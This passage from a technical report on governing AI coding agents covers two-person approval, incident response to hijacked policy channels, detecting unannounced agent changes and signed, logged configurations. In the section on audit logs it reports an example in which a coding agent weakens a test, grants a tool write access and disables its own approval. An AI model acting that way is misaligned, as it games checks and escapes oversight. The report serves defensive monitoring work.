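10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0914

Subtracting this from the first figure gives about a 0.4% chance of losing two or more accounts. Requiring two administrators therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 22. The attacker also has to be able to use both stolen accounts at the same time. If the company discovers each theft within 30 days, only about 16% of pairs stolen in the same year would overlap, lowering the risk to about 0.07%.

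These figures assume that an honest administrator always refuses an intruder's request. In practice, a busy colleague may approve a change because it comes from a familiar name. If approvers let through one malicious request in ten, the yearly risk with two-person approval is

0.4% + (9.1% × 0.1) ≈ 1.3%

If they let through half, it is about 5%, and the company has lost most of the benefit. The approver needs to see the old and new settings side by side, along with the number of machines affected, and should confirm any unusual request by phone.

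Independence is the weaker assumption, because administrators at one company sign in through the same identity system, install the same tools and receive the same convincing phishing messages. One may also be able to reset another's password. At Binance, each compromise made the next more likely. The intruders used what they learned from the first engineer to choose later targets, and used the second engineer's computer to reach two more.

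Suppose some shared cause, such as a fault in the sign-in system, has a 1% chance each year of exposing several administrators together. The chance of losing at least two accounts becomes

1 − (0.9957 × 0.99) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

That single shared weakness more than triples the risk. The two-person rule still helps, since the chance of losing at least one account is now above 10%. But hiring more administrators or requiring a third approver from the same team would do little to reduce the risk from that weakness.

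Approval works better when the two approvers come from different teams, such as the security team and the team that runs the agents, and use separately managed computers. Neither should be able to reset the other's access or change the list of approvers alone.

An AI agent should not count as the second person when a change requires two people. If an administrator's agent proposes a change and the administrator approves it, an intruder on that administrator's computer may control both the proposal and the approval. For the same reason, one employee with two administrator accounts should not count as two people.

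### What a second approver costs in an emergency

At 3 a.m., the second administrator may be asleep. If each administrator has a 30% chance of answering within ten minutes at night, the chance that at least one of the other administrators answers is 96% in a team of ten and 66% in a team of four.

Fewer administrators also means fewer accounts to steal, so the two goals conflict:

| Administrators | At least one account lost in a year | At least two lost | Another administrator answers at night |
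|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 66% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 96% |

The last column applies when nobody has agreed to be available. A company can avoid the choice by keeping four administrators and paying two of them to be on call each night.

Even a quick second approval takes time. If an order to stop Stryker's erasures had needed a second approver who took 15 minutes to respond, the system would have erased roughly another

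444 × 15 ≈ 6,700 devices

A company should therefore let one person take steps that reduce what agents can do and are easy to reverse, such as pausing a rollout, disabling a tool, ending open sessions or returning to the last approved configuration. It should require two people for changes that widen an agent's permissions, add a hook or a tool server, or appoint an administrator. Erasing devices should also require two people, because nobody can undo it.

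An intruder with a stolen account could stop every agent in the company if stopping them requires only one person. For most companies this would cause a brief disruption and reveal the stolen account. Where stopping an agent is dangerous, such as when it helps manage a hospital's supplies, the company should require two people to approve a stop as well, and keep someone available at all hours.

Some emergencies need a widening change, such as when an agent has lost access to the server it needs to repair. A company can keep an emergency account that lets one person make the change alone, and store the account's security key in a safe. Using the account should immediately alert all the other administrators, and the change should expire after a few hours unless a second person confirms it. The company should test the account a few times a year, as vendors should test their kill switches.

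### Responding to a hijacked channel

Suppose a company has 600 open Claude Code sessions, each of which checks for policy changes once an hour. At 9:10, an intruder uses an Owner's account to loosen the cloud policy, and at 9:50 someone notices. By then, about 400 of the sessions will already have the intruder's version.

One administrator first pauses every other policy change and rollout, and stops unattended agents, since nobody is watching what they do under the looser rules. Before anyone overwrites the bad policy, someone saves a copy of it and the access logs, because investigators will need both.

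A freeze can disrupt service. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals while it checked its systems, according to its *Security Incident Update*. It restored withdrawals four weeks after the theft, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). Companies should decide beforehand who can order a freeze, so that staff don't spend the first hour of an incident looking for an executive to approve it.

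If enough people are available, administrators should revoke the intruder's access during the repair, because an intruder who is still signed in can undo it. Changing the stolen account's password may leave existing sessions open, so administrators have to end those too. They also need to look for accounts, tokens and approvers that the intruder added. They should do all this from a computer they have reason to trust.

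Then they should check that each revoked credential has stopped working, which would have revealed Cline's mistake. They should also replace any credentials that an agent held if the intruder could have used the agent to read them. Binance went further by rebuilding systems and retiring the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*).

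The company then needs to restore a known configuration from a copy kept outside the system under attack. The copy has to predate the intruder's first access, not just the first visible damage. At Binance, more than four months passed between the first infection in June and the theft on 29 October, so a copy from the day before the theft could already have contained the intruder's changes.

Suppose an Owner in the example restores the approved policy at 10:00. By then about 500 sessions have received the bad policy, and each will keep it until its next hourly check, so the last will not recover until almost 11:00. Asking everyone to restart Claude Code fixes this in minutes, as long as the message reaches them.

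If the problem came in a vendor's release, customers have to block that version and return to an earlier one. They may also have to remove what the bad release left behind. Developers who updated Cline to version 2.4.0 still had to uninstall OpenClaw.

After restoring the policy, the company should review what its agents did between 9:10 and the last restart, because correct settings do not undo those actions.

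Vendors should start telling users early, even with incomplete facts. Users need to know which settings or versions were affected, between what times, and what to do now. Stryker answered questions about each product, telling hospitals, for example, that its beds and defibrillators were safe to use. This mattered because some hospitals or their software suppliers had paused data transfers as a precaution, and some hospitals had kept Stryker's sales staff out.

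Early statements about an attack can be wrong. From 12 March, Stryker told customers that it had found no malware, and Lobo's letter of 16 March stated flatly that the attackers had deployed none. On 23 March, the company reported that investigators had found a malicious file, which the intruder had used to run commands and hide activity. It said that the file could not spread. The letter would not have needed correcting if it had said only that Stryker had found no malware so far. Stryker published the correction on the same page as its earlier statements, where customers could compare them.

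The message also has to go through a channel that the intruder can't cut off. Stryker's staff in Ireland were reportedly using WhatsApp to learn when they could return to work, and some had lost the contents of their phones. A company can keep a list of personal numbers outside its systems and agree in advance where it will post instructions.

Employees often know about a break-in before the company does, but they may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee whose device was infected during a fake job interview has to admit to looking for another job to report it. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report this.

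## Detecting that an agent has changed

The best evidence that an agent has changed is a record of what changed, who changed it and when. Changelogs and published prompts are weaker evidence because the vendor decides what goes into them. Behavioural tests are the weakest because they show at most that something is different, but they may be the only way to notice an unannounced change on the vendor's servers.

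### Records of policy changes

When an Owner edits Claude Code's cloud policy, the edit goes into an audit log. According to Anthropic, each entry includes the type of action, the account and device that performed it, and references to the old and new values. Companies read the log through a compliance API or an export, but must first ask their Anthropic account team for access. They should do this before they have an incident to investigate. They should also keep a dated copy of each approved policy, in case the log's references don't include the full text.

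OpenAI describes no comparable log in its guide to managing Codex. It advises administrators to put policies delivered through MDM under change control and to compare users' local settings with the managed policy periodically. A company can keep its Codex policy in a code repository, which records the author and date of each edit, but edits made directly in the web console will not appear there.

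An audit log records what administrators ordered, which may differ from what the machines are running. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that detection requires comparing the recorded changes with an independently observed state. A mismatch can reveal an unauthorised change or a gap in the record. Coding agents now write some of their own configuration, so they are a concern as well as outsiders. In the paper's example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval that governed that tool.

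An administrator can inspect Claude Code on a single machine by running `/status` and `/permissions`. `claude doctor` also shows the result of the last attempt to fetch the cloud policy: the settings loaded, the organisation has none, the fetch failed, or Claude Code skipped it. A skipped fetch is worth investigating because it can mean that a developer has pointed Claude Code at a different API address, which stops the cloud policy from arriving.

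Checking hundreds of machines this way is impractical, so a company might use a ConfigChange hook, which runs a command when settings change. The hook can log edits to local settings files, including the managed settings file. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not run it when cloud settings arrive or refresh, or when an MDM profile or registry policy changes. A company relying on the hook would miss a new policy sent to every laptop in one of these ways. The hook also can't block changes to managed policy.

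A newer telemetry event fills much of this gap. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code can send `managed_settings_resolved` to a company's monitoring system when a session starts, when the managed settings change during the session, and when a policy stops Claude Code from running. By default, the event names the sources of the policy but omits its contents. Setting `OTEL_LOG_MANAGED_SETTINGS=1` adds a redacted copy and a hash of the whole policy. Anthropic notes that machines with the same hash run the same policy, so if 599 laptops report one hash and one laptop reports another, the administrator can identify which laptop to check.

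The hash matters more than the redacted copy because the copy hides commands, web addresses and model names. If an intruder replaced the script in an audit hook, the copy would look the same but the hash would change.

### Telemetry from agents at work

Claude Code and Codex can send events to a company's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Codex's events cover users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, tool server use, and network requests that its proxy allowed or blocked. OpenAI uses them to investigate security alerts about its own staff's agents. Enterprise and Edu customers can also get Codex activity logs through OpenAI's Compliance Platform.

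Several of Claude Code's events can reveal an unannounced change. The event for each model request records the model used. Since version 2.1.301, the event for each tool decision has also recorded the permission mode and, in auto mode, the reviewing model's verdict. If an update moved a team from Manual to auto mode, the recorded mode would change from `default` to `auto`. Claude Code also sends an event for every active plugin and hook at the start of a session.

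The cause of a change can be harder to find than the change itself. When Claude Code allows an action without asking anyone, it usually gives the source of the decision as `config`. That label covers the user's own rules, the organisation's policy, the permission mode and the reviewing model. An administrator can therefore see that permission prompts have become rarer, but not which setting caused the change.

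A company can see the instructions the model receives by setting `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, which saves each request with its system prompt and tool descriptions. The saved requests also contain the whole conversation, so a test machine with no confidential work is the best place to do this.

The vendor can change the telemetry too. Anthropic has withdrawn an event called `safety_event`, which recorded cases such as refused tool calls. In versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311, a session stops sending it at its next feature-flag refresh, and later versions never send it. In those earlier versions, an alert built on the event would have stopped firing even though nobody had updated the program or edited the company's settings. Monitoring should therefore raise an alarm when expected events stop arriving. Administrators should also set the exporter in managed settings, because otherwise a developer can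 turn the export off.

### The missing history of flags

None of the events in Anthropic's monitoring documentation lists the flag values that a session received. In Codex, `codex features list` shows the flags on one machine at one moment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a way for customers to get a dated history of the flags that applied to them, and buyers should assume that other vendors don't offer one until those vendors show that they do.

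Codex users can build a partial history by saving the command's output every day. For Claude Code, a company can run a test session every day, save the tool list and system prompt, and compare them across days. This will detect flags that add a tool or alter the prompt, but not other flags.

### Changelogs and published prompts

A changelog is good evidence of a change but not of its effects, which the developers may not know themselves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent for the Qwen models, with the same model each time. Version 0.1.5, released a day after 0.1.4, used 52% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) but solved the same share of tasks. One of the changes they hold responsible was titled "Simplify and Improve Search Tools". All of the changes had passed the project's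 automated checks, and even a careful reader of the release notes would not have expected a much larger bill.

Some vendors publish their system prompts, so anyone can compare two versions and see which sentences changed. Anthropic has published dated prompts for its Claude chat apps since 2024. After an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

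A published prompt doesn't prove that the server is using the same text. An unauthorised edit to the live prompt would appear in the public copy only if a person or script copied it there. A chat app's prompt also differs from a coding agent's, and a single published version can't show text that the vendor gives only to some users. For Claude Code, the requests saved on a user's own machine are better evidence.

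### Testing whether the model has changed

Researchers used to look for changes by giving a model a long list of questions and comparing its scores. The best-known example is a 2023 study of ChatGPT. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this approach took thousands of queries, and that the study compared explicitly different versions. The study therefore does not show that a model can change secretly under a fixed name. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

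Recent tests are much cheaper because they look for any difference in a model's output and don't measure its quality. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and some services return the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Because these values vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, the test averages them over ten earlier answers and ten later ones. It then checks whether the gap between the two averages is larger than would usually result from randomly dividing the same twenty answers into two groups of ten. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the test every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test made of 100 algebra questions.

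Chauvin and colleagues used this method to watch 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details. The count of 37 is an estimate because nobody confirmed what had happened.

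Some tests for changes in a model need its token probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works without them, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can make one of the two stop appearing. The test sends five such prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones for each prompt.

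Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One matched a public changelog entry, which recorded that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two more may relate to another entry in the same changelog. The remaining five have no public explanation, and some could be changes to hardware or software rather than to the model.

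Customers who buy access through a reseller worry instead that it may supply a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts at the limit of the genuine model's knowledge. The genuine model repeats its answers, including its mistakes, while other models give different ones. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the model several tools that would do the same job and records which one it picks.

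| Test | One check | Changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, 2025 | 10 requests | AUC 0.92 | Depends on the threshold |
| Near-tied prompts, 2026 | 15 requests | AUC 0.90 | Depends on the threshold |
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | 105 to 681 questions | 155 of 155 swapped models | 0 of 16, and 0 of 28 in a later round |
| Choice of tool (Wang and colleagues) | 1,000 requests | 630 of 630 pairs of models | 0 of 36, but 7% when the provider adds its own prompt |

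AUC measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. A value of 0.90 means the test scores a randomly chosen changed model higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one 90% of the time. AUC is not an error rate, because error rates depend on the threshold the user sets. A lower threshold catches more changes but gives more false alarms. The zeros in the last column mean there were no false alarms in 44 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

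Small error rates add up when a test runs often. If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, running it daily on an unchanged model produces

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year

A team without statistical tools can start more simply, by comparing features such as the number of words in each answer and the share of words longer than six letters. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

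These tests respond differently to an edited prompt. Wang and colleagues designed theirs to ignore the provider's prompt, because resellers often add their own text and a test that reacted to it would wrongly flag honest ones. Two older tests raised false alarms in 67% and 53% of such cases. A company that suspects its vendor of editing a prompt therefore learns little from a "same model" result. The two cheaper tests should react to any change that affects the first token, but their controlled trials changed the model's weights, not its prompt.

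All of these tests also bypass the agent's harness, so even a perfect one would have missed the changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

### Testing whether the agent has got worse

To test the whole agent, a company has to give it tasks and count how many it completes. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 200 tasks. If the company drew another 200 tasks of the same kind, the result would vary by chance, with a standard error of

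√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

A month later, the agent passes 77% of a fresh set of 200. Both results contain random error, so the standard error of their difference is larger, about 4 points. If nothing had changed, a drop of 3 points or more would still appear in about 23% of such comparisons. The company can't tell from this result whether the agent has got worse.

To detect a real fall from 80% to 77%, it needs far more tasks. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real drop, called 80% power. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of tasks on each side:

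(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

That makes about 5,900 runs in total, and each run may take an agent many minutes.

Giving the agent the same tasks before and after reduces the number. Most of the variation between two fresh sets comes from one set happening to contain harder tasks. When the tasks stay the same, those that always pass or always fail cancel out, and only tasks whose result differs between the two runs add noise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran each task twice on every release, and the two runs agreed 87.7% of the time, so 12.3% differed by chance. With that figure, the company needs about

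(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.123 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,070 tasks

on each side, a little over a third as many. Their agent solved only about 30% of its tasks, so a company should measure the rate of disagreement for its own agent. If the company has just 200 tasks, it can run each one six times before and six times after. The result then applies to those 200 tasks, and the company has to judge whether they resemble its real work.

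With 200 tasks run once on each side, the smallest drop that the company would catch 80% of the time is

2.8 × √(0.123 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

A change in an agent can show up more clearly in its token use than in the share of tasks it solves. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 releases of Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks. The share solved ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and random variation probably explains some but not all of that spread. The average number of tokens per task, however, rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

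*AgentAssay* (2026) reports cutting the cost of a regression check, which tests whether a new version of an agent is worse, from hundreds of dollars to under ten. Its method summarises an agent's behaviour in a compact "fingerprint", which is also suitable for monitoring an agent in use.

### Changes that tests miss

An average hides a change that affects few cases. Suppose a new instruction causes harm in one task out of 500. The chance that a random set of 200 tasks includes no such case is

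0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

In the other third of cases, the test will usually show only one extra failure, which looks like noise. A change that appears only under rare conditions is even harder to detect if the test never creates those conditions. For example, no number of fresh sessions would have triggered Claude Code's caching bug.

Testing can miss a change aimed at only a few users. If a vendor gives new behaviour to 1% of installations, a company's one test account has a 99% chance of being outside that group. If the vendor targets a single employee, only evidence from that employee's own sessions can reveal the change.

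Sometimes a fault affects a fraction of all users' requests. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, although at their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, a reseller had to swap the model in 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models, before the researchers' test detected the swap 95% of the time.

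A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using questions that resemble ordinary requests and sending each one only once. The test can still miss a change if an honest provider rolls it out in stages and the test account isn't included. Telemetry from real work is the better check for targeted changes, because it covers people and situations that a test set leaves out.

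### A routine for a small team

A monitoring routine has to be cheap enough to keep running and raise few enough alerts that people still read them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a four-month pilot of a monitoring tool called AgentEval. Of its 23 alerts, eight were real regressions, 12 were borderline and three were false. That is about one or two alerts a week, which a small team can probably handle if it knows what to do with each.

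The following routine should suit a team with one part-time administrator:

1. **Keep one test machine.** Give it an ordinary account, a sample project and no confidential files. Let it receive updates and flags like everyone else's machine, and save its full requests.
2. **Compare its state every day.** A script starts two sessions, because some flags take effect only in the second. It saves the program version, the model, the permission mode, the policy hash, the system prompt and the tool list, then shows any difference from the day before. For Codex, it also saves the list of features.
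3. **Test the permissions every day.** Ask the agent to run three harmless commands: one the policy allows, one that needs approval and one it forbids. If the second runs without asking, someone should investigate that day. This needs no statistics, and it catches the kind of change that matters most.
4. **Watch the other machines.** Raise an alert for an unfamiliar policy hash, a sudden move to auto mode, or a machine that is in use but sends no events. Check each alert against the audit log and the vendor's changelog.
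5. **Run the same 200 tasks every week.** Record the pass rate, tokens, tool calls and time. Include some sessions that have been idle overnight. Repeat the test if the pass rate falls by 7 points or the tokens rise by a quarter.
6. **Write down complaints.** Note the date, version and model whenever a developer says the agent seems worse. Several similar complaints in a week justify an extra test, even if the pass rate looks normal.

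Repeating a positive weekly test before acting on it removes most false alarms. At the 5% significance level, an unchanged agent would trigger about 2.6 false alarms a year, but the test and its repeat would both give a false alarm only about once every eight years.

When the repeat confirms a change, the team can look for the cause by altering one thing at a time: first the program version, then the feature flags, then the account. If the previous version restores the earlier results, the update is the likely cause. If turning off feature flags restores them, the cause is probably a flag, although in Claude Code this step can also affect auto mode's reviews. If a second account on the same version gets different results, that suggests a staged rollout or a targeted rule. If none of these makes a difference, the change is probably in the model or on the vendor's servers, and the team should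 send the vendor its dated results and ask what changed.

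## Signing configuration and recording it in public logs

A customer who suspects an unannounced change can ask the vendor, but usually has no way to check the answer. Cryptography can help by limiting which configurations an agent accepts, and by creating a record that the vendor can't rewrite without someone noticing.

### What a signature proves

A vendor that signs its settings files keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into the agent. To sign a file, the vendor hashes it and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The agent uses the public key to check the signature against the file it received. The check fails if an intruder on the download server has altered even one letter of the file.

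A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, not that the signer had permission, that the file is the latest one, or that other customers received the same file. The Orion updates with the hidden back door carried SolarWinds' genuine signature because the intruders had added their code before the company signed the updates.

Intruders can also gain access to the signing keys. TheRouter's *OpenAI's TanStack Supply Chain Breach*, a secondhand account, reports that a tampered software library got onto two OpenAI employees' computers in May 2026. The code repositories those employees could open reportedly held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign Codex and its other apps. Anyone with a working copy of such a certificate can sign a program so that it appears to come from OpenAI.

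### Signed policy copies in Codex and Claude Code

Codex signs the copy of an organisation's cloud policy that it saves on each machine. The signature covers the policy, the time of signing, how long the copy is valid, and the user's identity, according to *Cache cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026), a developer's note from February 2026. If it covered only the policy, a developer could use a colleague's looser file or keep using an old one indefinitely. If any of these details fails the check, Codex ignores the copy and fetches the policy again.

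The signing key is inside the Codex program, so every user has a copy of it. gt-oai writes that the signature is meant to stop only "unsophisticated tampering", since a determined user could build a version of Codex without the check. That level of protection is reasonable for a policy aimed at cooperative employees.

Since 31 October, Claude Code has refused saved policies that fail verification, at least for Team and Enterprise logins. Anthropic doesn't explain in its changelog how the verification works. A skilled user might be able to forge a policy if the program on the laptop signs it, but not if Anthropic signs it on its own servers. On 30 October, Anthropic made Claude's file tools prompt for permission before editing the saved policy, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen its own rules.

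These checks protect a customer's policy after it reaches the machine, but the customer can't use them to find out whether the vendor has changed its own flags or prompts.

On cloud providers, Claude Code downloads a signed file of model settings from Anthropic. An intruder on Anthropic's download server could not alter the file without breaking the signature, but might be able to keep serving an old file whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the file needs an expiry date or the program has to remember the newest version it has seen, but the changelog mentions neither.

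### The Update Framework

The Update Framework is an open specification that guards against old files as well as altered ones. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It can deliver any kind of file, including a prompt or a set of flag rules.

The framework divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

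- **Root** lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys should stay offline.
- **Targets** lists the hash and size of every file that a program may accept.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of each targets list. This prevents an attacker from combining, for example, a new prompt with an old tool list.
- **Timestamp** confirms at short intervals which snapshot is the latest.

Suppose a vendor releases version 42 of an agent's settings, which turns off a dangerous tool that version 41 allowed. The agent first looks for a new root file. It accepts one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it, and if its version number is exactly one higher. Next it checks the timestamp file's signature, version and expiry date. It uses the timestamp file to find the snapshot, then the targets list, and finally the settings file, whose hash must match the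 one in the targets list.

An attacker who controls the laptop's network connection could keep supplying version 41. If the laptop has already received version 42, it rejects the older version. If it hasn't, it can detect the problem only when the timestamp expires, so a timestamp that lasts 24 hours lets the attacker hide version 42 for at most a day.

The framework then reports the failure and leaves the response to the program. If the agent keeps using version 41, the dangerous tool stays on. Using expiry dates therefore also means deciding whether the agent should fail open or closed.

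Claude Code has a simpler precaution against old settings. Anthropic says that Claude Code's request for the cloud policy includes an instruction to proxies not to answer from a saved copy. A properly configured proxy will comply, but a malicious one could ignore the instruction.

If the system that signs the regular timestamps breaks down, every laptop's settings expire even though nobody has attacked anything. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from an open-source project for signing software, calls these timestamps, or "heartbeats", the framework's most controversial part because the threat they address is narrow. For an agent, that threat is more serious than it sounds, because an attacker who can freeze the settings can also block a kill switch.

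Each role can require signatures from several keys. This resembles two-person approval, except that the user's machine checks the signatures. An intruder who controls a vendor's flag server could skip an approval step that the server enforces, but could not supply the missing signatures. If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the requirement, the specification advises assuming that they have taken over the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

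The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. A vendor could let its prompt team sign only prompt files, and let one on-call engineer sign only a list of disabled tools. The agent would have to use that list only to turn tools off, because otherwise someone who stole the engineer's key could widen the agent's permissions.

The framework forbids using automated signing keys to approve files that a program will install, but many flag services calculate each user's flag values on request and so have to sign them automatically. To get the full protection, the vendor would need to sign the flag rules in advance and let each agent work out its own values.

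### How a public log works

A vendor that follows the framework can still sign a special configuration for one customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that its operator can add to but can't edit or shorten without outsiders being able to tell.

The log stores its entries in a hash tree. If there are eight entries, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root hash. The operator signs and publishes the root hash. Changing any entry would change the root hash.

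To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The agent hashes its own configuration, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. If they match, its configuration is in the log.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. With a million entries and hashes of 32 bytes each, the size is

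log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, so 20 hashes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes

A proof for a log with a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The vendor can send the proof with the configuration, so the agent doesn't have to contact the log.

A dishonest operator could still try to replace the tree, or show one customer a different tree from everyone else. Outside parties called witnesses guard against this by saving each root hash and checking that every new tree contains the old one unchanged. If an agent accepts only root hashes that independent witnesses have also signed, the operator can't prepare a private log for one customer without the witnesses' help.

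The log provides evidence of a harmful configuration if somebody checks it, but does not stop the configuration from reaching users. The vendor can watch for entries that its staff did not make, which would reveal a stolen key. Customers and researchers can watch for entries that the vendor never announced. Agents may already have acted on a harmful configuration by the time anyone notices it.

### Where logs are in use

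The oldest large example is Certificate Transparency. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, so a certificate issued to the wrong person can help an attacker impersonate a site. The Hacker News (2026) describes Certificate Transparency as an open framework that requires issuers to record their certificates in public logs. It works partly because website owners have a strong reason to watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits it with greatly reducing wrongly issued certificates.

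Sigstore runs a similar public log, called Rekor, for signatures on software.

Google has recorded the official system software for its Pixel phones in a public log since October 2021. To check a phone, the owner connects it to a computer and runs a program that looks for the phone's software in the log. Few owners are likely to do this, but anyone who finds an unlogged version has evidence that something is wrong.

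In 2026, Google extended public logging to its Android apps and some parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". If a Google app released after 1 May 2026 has a valid signature but no log entry, Google did not intend to release it. The missing entry would help expose the use of a stolen key, an insider's unauthorized release or a version made for a single target.

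The announcement covers apps and system modules but does not mention the settings those apps fetch later. A log of programs alone would not have shown Epic's payment button, because Epic turned it on from its own server.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, comes closer to what an agent would need because it covers software running on servers. Each server starts only code that Apple has signed, and its hardware produces an attestation, which is a signed statement of what the server is running. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device automatically checks the attestation against a public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. The device won't send data to a server that fails the check.

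Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a user. An outside company relays each request and hides the device's IP address, and the request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user. The system that assigns requests to servers therefore can't send a chosen person's requests to a compromised server.

Private Cloud Compute still has some settings that can change while the system is running. A table of contents for Apple's security guide, collected by ConductAtlas, lists an appendix on them. Anyone copying the design for an agent would need to decide which settings to log, since an unlogged setting could undo much of the benefit.

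Apple (2026) announced on 8 June that it was working with NVIDIA to extend the system to Google's cloud. The rollout began as a preview over the summer, and Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year, according to InfoQ (2026). Google also announced a preview of cheaper cloud machines for confidential AI work, which may make it easier for other vendors to offer similar checks.

### What a log could cover in an agent

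A log could cover program updates, including the prompts and defaults inside them, much as Google's log covers its apps. It could also cover flag rules that the agent downloads and applies itself.

The laptop can't check the model or the server-side reviews so easily. A vendor could log the hash of a model's weights, but the customer would need attestation to know that the server was using those weights. The same is true of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

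A GitHub repository, such as the one xAI promised for Grok's prompts, has some of the properties of a public log because each saved version includes a hash of the one before it. Anyone who keeps a copy can tell if the owner rewrites its history. To tie the live prompt to the published one, the program that receives the prompt would also have to reject any version that lacks proof that it was published.

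### When every user has a different configuration

Twenty on/off flags have about a million possible combinations. Logging them all is technically easy, since the proof that a given configuration is in the log would still take only 640 bytes. But nobody could review a million entries, so a configuration made to target one person would not stand out.

The vendor can instead log the rules that produce the configurations. For example, a rule might turn on "new-file-search" for 5% of installations. Each agent would calculate its own bucket from its identifier, so staged rollouts would still work. Anyone reading the log could see a rule that applied to only one installation.

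Prompts need similar treatment, because they may include the date or the name of the open folder. The vendor can log a template with blanks and specify what may go in each one, since a blank that accepts any text could hold instructions that don't appear in the log.

The vendor gives up some privacy and flexibility by logging its rules. The rules may name customers or reveal unreleased features. The vendor can replace customers' names with random identifiers, so outsiders would see that a rule singles someone out, but not whom. The vendor would also have to stop targeting users by details available only on its server, or move those decisions into rules the agent can check.

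### Commercial secrets

Vendors may not want competitors to read their prompts, and publishing the rules of a safety check could help attackers avoid it. One answer is to log only hashes. The Pixel log, for example, records a build's name and a hash but no personal data, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*.

A hash lets the vendor prove later which text it was using on a given date. It also lets two customers confirm that they received the same configuration. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether a change removed a permission prompt or corrected a spelling mistake.

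Hashes also do little to hide short values. If a flag can only be true or false, anyone can hash both values and see which one matches. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number to each value before hashing it. The vendor can then give that number to an auditor who needs to check the entry.

The case for secrecy is weaker for text that reaches the user's machine than for checks that stay on the server. Claude Code's system prompt is already in users' local transcripts, so Anthropic would reveal little to a determined competitor by recording it in a public log.

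A vendor can also publish the text after a delay. Apple promises to release the software behind each log entry within 90 days, or when the relevant updates become available if that is sooner. Ninety days would be too long for an agent. The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 each lasted less than 45 days, so Anthropic could have reversed all of them before it had to publish anything.

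Even so, publishing a hash on the first day would have given users a date to compare with their complaints. A hash would help less with an agent that changes every few days, because almost any complaint would come soon after some log entry. Publishing prompts and flags after a week or two seems a better compromise, with longer delays for the details of safety checks.

### Emergency changes

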